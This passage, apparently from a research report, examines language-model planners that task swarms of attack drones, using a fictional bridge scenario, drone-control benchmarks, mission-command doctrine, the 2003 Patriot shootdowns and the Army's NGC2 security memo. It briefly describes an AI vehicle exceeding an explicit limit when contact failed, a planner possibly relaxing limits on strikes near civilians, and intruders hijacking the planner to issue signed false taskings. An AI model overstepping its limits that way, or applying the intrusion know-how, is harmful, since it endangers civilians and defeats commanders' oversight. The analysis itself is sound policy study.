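| Central | The planner gives each of the twelve drones its vehicle | High-capacity links from every drone to the planner | If the planner dies, all new taskings; if a drone dies, only that drone |
| Hierarchical | The planner tasks two lead drones, and each directs five others | Links from the planner to the leaders, and from the leaders to their groups | If a leader dies, contact with its group until another takes over |
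| By consensus | The drones announce their flight times to each vehicle, and the lowest bid wins | Low-capacity links among the drones | One bidder |
| Emergent | Each drone picks a vehicle that no other drone is diving at | None, if the drones can see one another | Only that drone |

Central control can reach a good plan quickly because one computer has all the information, but depending on that computer is also a weakness. UNIDIR describes a partial remedy in which the swarm replaces a lost controller by a fixed rule, such as promoting the surviving drone with the lowest tail number. This works only if the promoted drone can do the controller's job, and in a hierarchy with one capable planner, the simple weapons can't.

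Consensus and emergent coordination survive losses better, and an enemy cannot cripple the whole swarm by destroying one machine. But they can take several rounds to reach a good solution, and if jamming splits an auction in two, each half may send drones at the same vehicle. Scharre adds that a fully decentralised swarm is harder to predict, which makes it harder for an officer to foresee what an approval will lead to.

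The sources disagree about how much communication central control requires. Scharre associates it with a need for high bandwidth, while Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, associate it with little traffic and short delays. Both can be right for different sizes of swarm, because a message from the centre needs only one hop, but every drone competes for the same channel.

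In Sadik and colleagues' own simulation, central control uses much more energy as the fleet grows. By their formulas, each drone in a fleet of 50 uses 260 units of energy per round under central control, about 31 under hierarchical control and 11 when it communicates only with its neighbours. They assumed these formulas and did not measure real radios, so the result illustrates the argument but does not test it.

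Scharre expected the best swarms to mix methods, using bandwidth when they have it and deciding locally when they don't. At the bridge, the planner could choose the stretch of road and the number of drones. The drones could then hold an auction on the way to decide which drone takes which vehicle.

### What a language model adds, and what it loses

A language model lets an officer give orders that no programmer anticipated. For example, the officer might type that an ambulance convoy is coming from the east and must get through, even if armoured vehicles are close behind it. A conventional planner could use this message only if someone had already built in a category for protected convoys and a rule for mixed traffic. A language model can work out which taskings conflict with the message and propose changes.

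The loss is repeatability. An assignment algorithm gives the same answer every time it receives the same table, whereas a language model can produce different plans from the same order. Iannoli's thesis shows how large the variation can be. He gave six models control of ten simulated drones on four missions and ran each combination ten times from identical starting conditions, so that any difference between runs came from the model. Four of the models succeeded this often:

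| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT 5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 100% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover an area, without the tool | 70% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Form a star | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Qwen3 8B, rarely completed anything. The first two rows are not directly comparable because runs with the tool required every drone to reach its assigned place and then land safely, while a run without it could pass if a single drone took off and landed inside the area. GPT 5.2's perfect score in the second row therefore means little. It scored 20% in the first row largely because drones reached their places but then failed to land and shut down properly.

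At a success rate of 60%, two runs from the same start have only a 52% chance of both succeeding or both failing. Even GLM 4.7, which succeeded ten times out of ten, could still have a true failure rate of around a quarter.

To make the star formation hard, Iannoli set the assignment algorithm to make the drones' journeys as long as possible, so that their paths would cross. There were three collisions in GPT 5.2's runs and two in GLM 4.7's.

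In the irrigation mission, the drones had to collect humidity and temperature readings, and the model then had to start irrigation if average humidity was 57% or lower or the temperature was at least 30°C. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT 5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to irrigate when it was required. One line of code would apply this rule correctly every time. Restrictions on when a drone may strike can be just as simple, so it makes little sense to have a language model apply them.

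Stronger models have appeared since these were released in 2025, so the success rates probably understate what current planners can do. Newer work still supports keeping calculations out of the model. In an early version of Sautenkov and colleagues' system, the language model wrote its own code for dispatching the drones, and one model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. The researchers then moved routing and dispatch into fixed software that the model can call but not rewrite. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) describes a similar division, with a language model coordinating the mission and conventional tools handling location, motion and scheduling.

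Experimental evidence also supports separating the planner from the pilots. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with four simulated drones. Each model attempted 30 episodes in each of two roles. In one role, the model flew all four drones itself. In the other, it acted as commander and wrote a short instruction for each drone, which was flown by a separate copy of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2.

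Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50.0% of episodes as the pilot and 93.3% as the commander. When it and other models were commanders, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flew the drones, so some of their gain came from better flying. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 provides the fairest comparison because it flew the drones in both setups, and its success rate rose from 53.3% as the pilot to 76.7% as the commander. Slow decisions were one reason models did worse as pilots. A leading model took about seven seconds to choose a move for all four drones, and a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers more than 100 metres in that time.

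Planning and flying were also separate skills. In the hardest task, the drones had to read three signs, add the numbers and enter the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 80% of the time as commanders, and no other model exceeded 40%. Park and colleagues also trained a small model to fly. Its success rate rose from 0% to 31% with a single drone but fell from 33.3% to 3.3% as a commander.

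None of these tests included an enemy who jams links, plants decoys or hides, so they show how well the models plan under cooperative conditions. They also provide little evidence of how sensitive a plan is to wording. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring this by rewording an order without changing its meaning and seeing how much the set of permitted actions changes. For the bridge, a tester could compare the taskings that result from "stop armoured vehicles crossing" and "deny the bridge to armour".

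### When the link fails

If the planner loses contact with a drone, the drone can return, wait or continue on its last tasking. Its makers must program this choice beforehand or the tasking must specify it, because nobody can instruct the drone once contact is lost. Suppose jamming cuts off all twelve drones at 02:57, three minutes before they are due to strike.

- If they return, nobody dies by mistake, but the column reaches the bridge. An enemy could defeat every attack with a jammer.
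- If they circle and wait, the planner can still use them should the link come back. They burn battery meanwhile, and the column will have left the stretch within a few minutes.
- If they continue, jamming no longer protects the column, but neither can a recall order reach the drones. If a scout sees at 02:58 that the vehicles belong to the commander's own side, the planner has no way to stop the attack.

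A tasking might have a drone return if it loses contact before entering the area and continue if it loses contact inside. Under that rule, the twelve drones would return if the jamming began while they were still on their way.

When a link breaks, the planner also can't tell whether a drone has carried out its orders. Iannoli's system sends commands through MAVLink, a common drone protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery, so the software checks a drone's position and flight mode instead of assuming that it received the command and acted on it. His control screen disables the command buttons for a drone it can't reach, so that an operator doesn't send orders blindly. A military planner may have to act without waiting for contact. If drone 23 stops responding at 02:57, it may have crashed or be about to strike. Sending a replacement could waste a drone, but sending none could let a vehicle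 through.

Only the limits already stored on board restrain a drone that continues while its radio is jammed. However long the jamming lasts, Drone 23 can strike only a tracked armoured vehicle inside the 800-metre strip, only until 03:10, and only if its camera detects no car, van or bus within 40 metres of the target. To obey the limits on place and time, the drone has to know its position and the time. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as radio, and a drone that then has to estimate its position may place the strip in the wrong part of the road.

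## Can mission command be applied to machines?

Long before radio, officers who had lost contact with headquarters could find that their orders no longer fitted what they saw. Prussia's answer was to tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. Most Western armies now teach this approach, called mission command, and some officers and defence researchers want to extend it to machines.

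### The doctrine

Prussia began reforming its army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers had noticed that field commanders often understood a battle better than the general staff did. They and their successors developed *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, which German regulations codified in 1888 after decades of debate and three wars. A commander gave each subordinate a goal, the means to reach it and a deadline, and the subordinate planned the rest. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought detailed plans lost most of their value once the main armies met, so officers had to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant going against earlier instructions.

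The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces American doctrine to these reforms. It lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order states the result to achieve but not the method. Disciplined initiative is the duty to follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the commander's intent and report when possible. A subordinate who is unsure whether to call the commander or seize a passing opportunity should act, if the action stays within the intent.

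One of the manual's examples comes from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and do as much damage as he could in the enemy's interior, and left the plan to him. Sherman replied six days later with a plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. The quoted part of Grant's letter had not asked for this, but Sherman could infer that it was needed because he knew that all the Union armies were meant to act together.

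Australia's 2024 doctrine is similar. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes its view that mission command is impossible without a commander's intent. The Australian definition of intent includes the method as well as the purpose and end state, which gives the subordinate a little less freedom than the American one. Australia also counts verification among its principles, so commanders still check the work of subordinates they trust.

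The opposite of mission command is detailed command, in which headquarters decides the method as well as the goal, and subordinates follow precise instructions and ask before departing from them. The US Army treats the choice as a matter of degree. Landing troops by helicopter needs tight control because many units must act in sequence, while pursuing a beaten enemy leaves room for initiative. Trust and legal and ethical ambiguity also affect how much control a commander should keep.

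The tasking for attack drone 23 is close to pure detailed command, because it fixes the method and leaves out the purpose.

### What a subordinate has to supply

Mission command depends on a subordinate who shares the commander's understanding of the situation. Officers acquire this through schooling, exercises and conversation, and the US Army wants even soldiers two levels down to remember the intent. Adding the intent to drone 23's message would achieve nothing because no software on board could use it. A planner built on a language model can restate the purpose of an order, answer questions about it and send back a plan, as Sherman did. But a fluent restatement is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from an officer, because language models are good at producing plausible text. Hepworth and colleagues settle for a "functional model" of the mission. They concede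 that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side and have not defined it for machines.

Subordinates also need judgment when the plan fails. In July 1943 high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea, and small groups did much of that work wherever they came down, cutting communication lines and ambushing enemy troops. An attack drone that wind carries outside its strip can only turn away. This limit is good, because a drone that chose new targets would be far more dangerous. The planner can improvise, as it does at the bridge when it sends four more drones after the two surviving vehicles.

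Mission command also requires subordinates who are willing to take responsibility. Under US doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and the subordinate remains accountable to the commander for how they use that authority. Two people therefore answer for a lieutenant's mistake. No court can try a planner or a drone, so only the commander answers for their mistakes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a defence official who said that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. This agrees with the doctrine, but it leaves nobody accountable at the level where the planner made its choice.

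Finally, soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. In US military law, obedience is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in 1968, and a court-martial convicted him of murder. During the same massacre, Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and villagers to protect them.

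An attack drone cannot judge whether an order is lawful. It can follow a programmed rule to turn away when a car is too close, but someone can delete that rule. A planner might refuse an order, since AI companies train language models to refuse some requests. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions, and an armed force can change both or buy another model. Losing people who can refuse orders also has political dangers beyond the doctrine.

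### The refugees on the eastern road

At 03:00, as the twelve attack drones reach the armoured column, a scout sees about 200 refugees, some with handcarts, walk onto the eastern road from a side track. The first of them are 600 metres from the bridge and heading towards it. A minute later, four armoured vehicles are burning, and the other two are 1.8 kilometres from the bridge and still moving.

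The refugees walk at 4 kilometres an hour in a line 200 metres long. The vehicles travel at 12, so they will catch up with the last of the refugees at 03:09. If the planner waits until 03:05 to send more drones, as it could before, the drones will strike at 03:10, when the vehicles are among the refugees. A strike at 03:08 would leave a gap of about 130 metres, but the drones would need their taskings by 03:03. An officer who has to approve the change now has two minutes instead of four.

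A lieutenant in charge of the same drones would know at once that the commander meant people on foot too, although the order mentioned only "civilian traffic". The lieutenant could strike early, send soldiers to get the refugees off the road, or let two vehicles cross and warn the troops on the other side. The lieutenant could also ask whether the crews were trying to surrender. If there was time, the lieutenant would radio the commander, and otherwise would decide and explain afterwards.

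Suppose the commander answered that the vehicles must not cross, whatever happened to the refugees. The law of war permits an attack that harms civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, so the lieutenant would have to weigh the two. But the lieutenant would have to refuse an order to fire on the refugees to clear the bridge, because the law prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians regardless of the military advantage.

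The planner could do some of this if the scout's vision software reports people on foot. It could bring the strike forward, add a rule about pedestrians to the new taskings, or hold the drones back and alert an officer. It could also take "traffic" to mean only vehicles, or treat stopping the armour as more important. Nobody would know in advance which it would do, even after a rehearsal the day before, because a language model can plan differently each time.

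An attack drone has even fewer options. Its tasking protects only cars, vans and buses, so it would not protect a family with a handcart. If the planner copied that rule into the new taskings, a drone that arrived late would dive at a vehicle surrounded by people. A rule against striking within 100 metres of any person would make the drone turn away, if its camera could pick out people at night. But the planner or an officer would have to add that rule before launch.

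The US Army delegates decisions partly because the person at the scene often has the best view. In the final seconds of an attack, the drone's camera may have the best view in the hierarchy, but the drone is the part of the hierarchy least able to use that information.

### Can intent be made explicit enough?

*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) argues that a soldier could give a commander's intent to an autonomous swarm if the soldier and the algorithm share a set of reference points. Kwon is a US Army major general, and Jensen is a reserve officer who teaches at the Marine Corps University. The soldier would state the objective, the wider purpose, and any limits and preferences, and the algorithm could return an estimate of the chance of success. To supply the reference points, the Army would record as data the exercises and decisions that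 officers now learn from.

This would probably help in situations that resemble the recorded ones. But mission command matters most in situations that don't, and the refugees are a problem because nobody mentioned them in the order.

Hepworth and colleagues give a more detailed fictional example. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly hidden route. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must report and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves this later.

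They count this as disciplined initiative. They also use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, who had considered which principles of mission command could apply to machines. The last column applies the same principles to the attack drone at the bridge:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Attack drone 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | No |
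| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | No: the tasking leaves it out |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | No: it receives detailed instructions |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | No: it follows preset rules |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Only as a minimum recognition score set by others |

The story illustrates what mission command of a machine might look like, but it can't show that any machine is capable of it. The vehicle exceeded an explicit limit because nobody answered, and the only result was a slightly longer drive. If a planner at the bridge relaxed its limit on strikes near civilians for the same reason, the refugees could be killed. Anyone who gives intent to an armed system therefore has to say which limits still hold when contact is lost.

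Annett and Giordano (2025), writing for the US National Defense University in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, are more sceptical. They say that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent or judge the moral weight of consequences. They would give software more freedom in gathering intelligence, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and engaging targets. They accept that this causes delay. *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article on the same framework, puts less weight on occasional human intervention and proposes building the commander's intent and constraints into the software. In the bridge example, the first approach depends on an officer being able to judge the new strike in two minutes. The second depends on someone having worded a constraint well enough in advance to cover people on foot.

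### Does mission command end at the planner?

Even if a planner can receive a commander's intent, it may be able to pass on only detailed instructions. Hepworth and colleagues allow for a machine that delegates parts of its mission to other machines. But they also require greater autonomy, because a robot with only a few possible actions cannot interpret the commander's intent or plan around it. The attack drones do not meet that requirement.

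The usual reasons for delegating are also weak when a capable planner commands simple drones. Human commanders delegate because subordinates often know more about their part of the battle, and because nobody at headquarters can keep up with all the decisions. While the links work, the planner receives every scout's report and can write twelve taskings at once, whereas each drone has only its own camera. Detailed command is then sensible, but it becomes a weakness when jamming cuts the links or the situation changes after launch.

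If command by intent stops there, the planner exercises most of the judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly places the lethal decision in the software that commands the drone. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that a commander who delegates control to a machine should give it a framework of authority. At the bridge, that framework would have to specify whether the planner may order a second strike on its own once civilians are on the road.

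*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) instead compares combat AI to an elephant, which could act by itself in battle but needed an expert handler, called a mahout. When the defenders of Megara drove burning pigs at a besieging army's elephants in 266 BC, the elephants fled. The besiegers afterwards kept pigs with their elephants to get them used to each other. If the comparison is right, the planner would need not only a clearer statement of intent but also operators who know how it fails and can recognise the signs early. Those signs may be harder to see than an elephant's panic, however, because a mistaken plan can look like any other.

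### Does AI weaken mission command among humans?

Some military writers worry less about the machines themselves than about how AI will affect officers. In 2019 Jensen asked whether algorithms that move choice away from individuals were "fundamentally irreconcilable" with mission command, according to C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019). By 2025 he and Kwon were arguing that the two can work together. Adam Ropelewski also hopes they can in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), but warns that relying too heavily on algorithmic recommendations could weaken leaders' initiative.

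The problem predates AI planners. Air University's *Mission Command* describes how senior leaders with a live picture of the battlefield feel compelled to intervene when a junior commander departs slightly from what they expected. Junior commanders then lose the habit of deciding. Moltke warned in the nineteenth century that a commander who keeps intervening takes on so much of other people's work that he can no longer do all of it.

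A planner weakens Moltke's argument because it removes much of that burden. A colonel who once couldn't see the bridge or spare time for it can now watch the scouts' video and redirect forty drones with one sentence. A lieutenant near the bridge who wants to wait for the refugees may find that headquarters has already sent the drones. If this happens often, the lieutenant gets little practice at making decisions but will still have to make them alone when jamming cuts off headquarters.

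Other authors expect the opposite effect. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes commanders and staffs spending less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI can filter information in ways that reinforce mission command. The same software could produce either effect, depending on who receives the information and who may act on it. For example, an army could let the lieutenant task the drones and give the colonel only a summary. So far the dispute rests on argument and experience with older command systems, not on comparisons of units with and without AI planners.

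### "Meaningful human command"

The Pentagon now uses the language of command for its swarms. In CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the Chief Digital and AI Office says it wants autonomous systems to operate "under meaningful human command", but does not define the phrase there. The more familiar phrase in debates about autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control". That has no agreed definition either, but Hepworth and colleagues report four common elements:

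- Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions.
- They can intervene, and have enough time to do so.
- The makers have tested the system and shown that it is predictable and reliable.
- Named people are accountable for it, from design to retirement.

S. K. Devitt introduced "meaningful human command" to this debate in 2023. She modeled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what doctors may do if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would set out in advance what a weapon may do in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase to mean mission command extended to machines. They argue that constant supervision loses the benefits of autonomy and gives an enemy more links to attack.

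At the bridge, an officer with control over each strike would examine each vehicle, or at least watch each attack with time to stop it. Under command, the officer would set the goal, the limits and the events that the planner must report, and then answer for the result. Command is more practical when jamming is likely, but the officer may never see the refugees, and the limits have to cover them even though no one foresaw them. Major Jason DiNapoli is among those who still prefer the older standard, and he argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Department of Defense should adopt meaningful human control.

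From 2012 the US Army used "mission command" for a philosophy, a set of tasks and the equipment that supported them. According to the 2019 manual, which drops the term "mission command system", these multiple uses confused leaders. In March 2026 the Department of Defense again attached the name to software, asking companies in its *Multi-Entity Autonomy-Enabled Mission Command Reference Architecture* (2026) about "mission command" architectures for orchestrating autonomous systems.

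If "meaningful human command" is left undefined, an officer who approves the whole plan at 01:30 and goes to sleep might count as exercising it. The Army's doctrine is stricter. Commanders who issue mission orders must still check on their subordinates and give further guidance when they need it. A commander with a trusted lieutenant at the bridge could reasonably sleep, since the lieutenant would be awake at 03:00, could wake the commander, and would have to answer for the next strike. If the planner replaces the lieutenant, another person has to be awake with the authority to call off the drones.

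## Where in the hierarchy does risk concentrate?

A failure in the planner usually does the most harm, because everything below it acts on what it sends. But the drones and radio links can also fail, and some serious errors start there, so the person supervising the planner has to decide what to watch. Trouble at any level can come from a mistake, an enemy, or someone on the commander's own side who misuses the system. When American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, failures at several levels contributed.

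### One error rate, two kinds of night

Suppose all forty attack drones strike on the same night, and each has a 2% chance of hitting something it should not. If one drone's mistake makes another's no more likely, the expected number of wrong strikes is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, and the chance of exactly $k$ wrong strikes is

$$P(k)=\binom{40}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{40-k}$$

Now suppose instead that the drones are perfect, but the planner has a 2% chance of misreading the map and sending all forty to the wrong place. The expected number of wrong strikes is again 0.8, but the two nights look very different:

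| Wrong strikes | Each drone errs independently | The planner misdirects all forty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 98% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 0 |
| 2 | 14.5% | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 4.4% | 0 |
| 5 to 39 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 40 | Practically 0 | 2% |

Over 100 such nights, each force should expect 80 wrong strikes. Error-prone drones would spread them over somewhat more than half the nights, mostly one or two at a time, while an error-prone planner would produce forty at a time on about two nights.

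This affects how soon anyone discovers the problem. Error-prone drones have only a 4% chance of getting through four nights without a wrong strike, so their crews would know within a week. The error-prone planner has an even chance of getting through 34 such nights in a row, by which time the officers may have stopped checking its maps. Testers face the same difficulty, since a night with forty drones gives them forty trials of the drone but only one of the planner.

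In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. In his most extreme case, a faulty weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A one-way attack drone has a single warhead, so by itself it can make only one wrong strike, but a faulty planner could keep sending drones at the wrong targets until it has used up the whole fleet.

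An armed force can reduce that potential by launching in waves. At the bridge, the planner sent 12 drones first. If an officer had seen them hit the wrong road, the other 28 could have stayed on the ground. Waves help only if someone checks the results of each wave before the next one leaves, and a commander in a hurry may not wait.

The 2% is an illustration. A real planner's error rate would depend partly on its judgment about force, which researchers have studied mostly in wargames.

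### Errors that start below or beside the planner

The drones probably won't err independently, because drones of the same make carry the same recognition software. If an unusual camouflage net makes one of forty such drones mistake a fuel truck for a tank, it will probably fool the others too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Well before anyone proposed a language model as a planner, Scharre warned of one such failure, "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of identical weapons attack their own side because of a software error, a hack or something unexpected in their surroundings.

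Even a small shared flaw can raise the risk that many drones err at once. Suppose a tenth of each drone's 2% error rate comes from a flaw that all forty share and that the same conditions trigger. The chance that all forty err together is then 0.2%. That is a tenth of the chance with the faulty planner, but it is more than the chance of five or more errors if the drones erred independently.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a targeting model can fail in unfamiliar terrain. A model that learned from forest scenes may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Training on more landscapes doesn't necessarily fix this. If developers train a model on many kinds of terrain but test and tune it only in temperate Europe, it may get worse elsewhere without anyone noticing. These are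 scenarios rather than measured error rates. Every copy of the model would have the same weakness.

The planner could catch some of these mistakes because it receives the scouts' pictures after each strike. But it won't catch them if the scouts run the same recognition software as the weapons, since the scouts would then report a burning fuel truck as a burning tank.

Old data can cause a hierarchy to strike the wrong target even when every machine in it works perfectly. Suppose the map shows a barracks beside the eastern road, but the building became a clinic last year. The planner reasons correctly from the map, the drones fly to the right coordinates, and they hit the clinic. A better planner or a human staff officer could make the same mistake with the same map, so the most useful fix would be to correct the target list.

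### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer classifies objects in the sky. In automatic mode, it fires at threats unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft turned. The inquiry found contributing factors at almost every level, and most have a counterpart at the bridge:

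| What went wrong | Closest counterpart at the bridge |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world | The attack drone's stored description of a target |
| The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | The radio link |
| The battery had not loaded one set of codes for identifying friendly aircraft | Data that should have reached the drones before launch |
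| The aircraft's identification transponder had failed, probably without warning its crew | A friendly vehicle whose beacon is dead |
| The people who set the return route had not allowed for the Patriots' positions | The planner |
| The Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system | The officer who approves strikes |

The second shootdown is the closer parallel to a planner's error, because the fatal instruction came from higher in the chain of command. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing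 the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F-18.

The false track was the only technical fault in that sequence. The order was reasonable in itself, and the launcher worked as designed. The pilot died because the officer used "ready" to mean "prepare", but the launcher fired when it was set to "ready". Commanders had added the standby rule for safety, but it also turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. A planner that sends taskings to weapons from several manufacturers will depend on many words like "ready".

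Some of the trouble was decades old. One of the contractor's engineers had told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system built to fight at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. There was little friendly traffic there to confuse it. Over Iraq and Kuwait, by contrast, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

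Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. But they engaged only eleven targets, including those two aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against friends, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of a weapon's engagements. Attack drones would have the same problem on a road full of civilian cars.

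An article in Small Wars Journal attributes the 2003 Patriot failure to a single battery's identification system, and contrasts it with a future in which every node running the same AI model would repeat the failure. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the British inquiry blamed generic criteria in the Patriot's computer, which other batteries presumably shared. The failures stayed separate because few aircraft happened to match those criteria in front of a battery that lacked the right codes. If forty drones running the same model observe the same column in the same minute, that rarity will not keep their failures separate.

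A shared fault also does harm beyond the wrong strikes. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission first. If every brigade depended on one planner, a commander who lost confidence in it would have to stop all the brigades.

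### Why intruders want the command layer

An accidental planner error happens on a random night. An intruder who controls the planner can choose the night.

Enemies can attack the other parts too, but they gain less. Jamming stops new orders but doesn't give the enemy control. A forged tasking would give control, but the taskings at the bridge carry a digital signature, so a drone can reject a message that the planner didn't send. An enemy who captures a drone gets that one drone and a chance to study the software that all the others carry. Studying it can still be valuable, because an enemy who learns what the camera mistakes for a tank can build decoys that fool the whole fleet.

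An intruder who controls the planner can see where the commander's forces are and what they will do next. They can also alter that information or send taskings of their own. The digital signature does not prevent this, because the planner would sign the false taskings itself. The intruder need only move the marked stretch of road by a few hundred metres, and the result would look like an ordinary mistake.

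The planner also depends on other software for maps, radio, weather, supplies and drone control, often from many companies. If a network runs forty applications, and each has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that lets an intruder reach the rest, the chance of at least one such flaw in a year is 33%. Each new application may make the planner more useful, but it gives intruders another possible way in.

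### The Army's memo on its own network

The US Army is building a shared layer of this kind, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that it has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, built around Anduril's Lattice software, and that they support tasks such as military planning and drone operations. An Army AI planner would probably be separate from NGC2 but have to get its information and send its orders through something like it.

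On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official who handled security authorisation for the prototype, wrote an internal memo about it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025), which carried Reuters' reporting, the memo said the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone detecting it. It listed several problems:

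- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Each of these problems makes the others worse. A flaw in a minor application matters much more if that application can reach all the data, and without logs nobody can reconstruct what an intruder or a disloyal user did. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli, who complained of an apparent rush to add capabilities without real oversight.

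Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that developers had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing security problems. Security reviews of prototypes are supposed to find flaws, so that defence is partly fair. But missing access controls and logs are basic omissions, and the Army found them months after it had awarded the $100 million prototype contract.

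By August 2026 Army officials were describing a much stricter process. They told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences alongside its tests. During one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

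These measures answer the complaint about unchecked applications most directly. It is harder to judge from outside how well the Army has fixed access and logging, because most of the public evidence is statements by the Army and its contractors. *Army Modernization* (2026), by the GAO, which audits US government programmes for Congress, describes the Army's evaluation of a test in January and February 2026. The Army reported progress at every layer of the system but listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities as future work. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a harder exercise planned for that May would include electronic warfare and cyberattacks.

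Automatic isolation is a good defence against a compromised map or radio application, but it is more awkward if the suspicious application is the planner. Isolating the planner would cut off forty drones at once, and an enemy who learned what triggers isolation could cause it deliberately. The Army would need a second planner or a human staff ready to take over. Some soldiers at the August exercise kept whiteboard maps as backups, though mainly because they were still learning to use their tablets.

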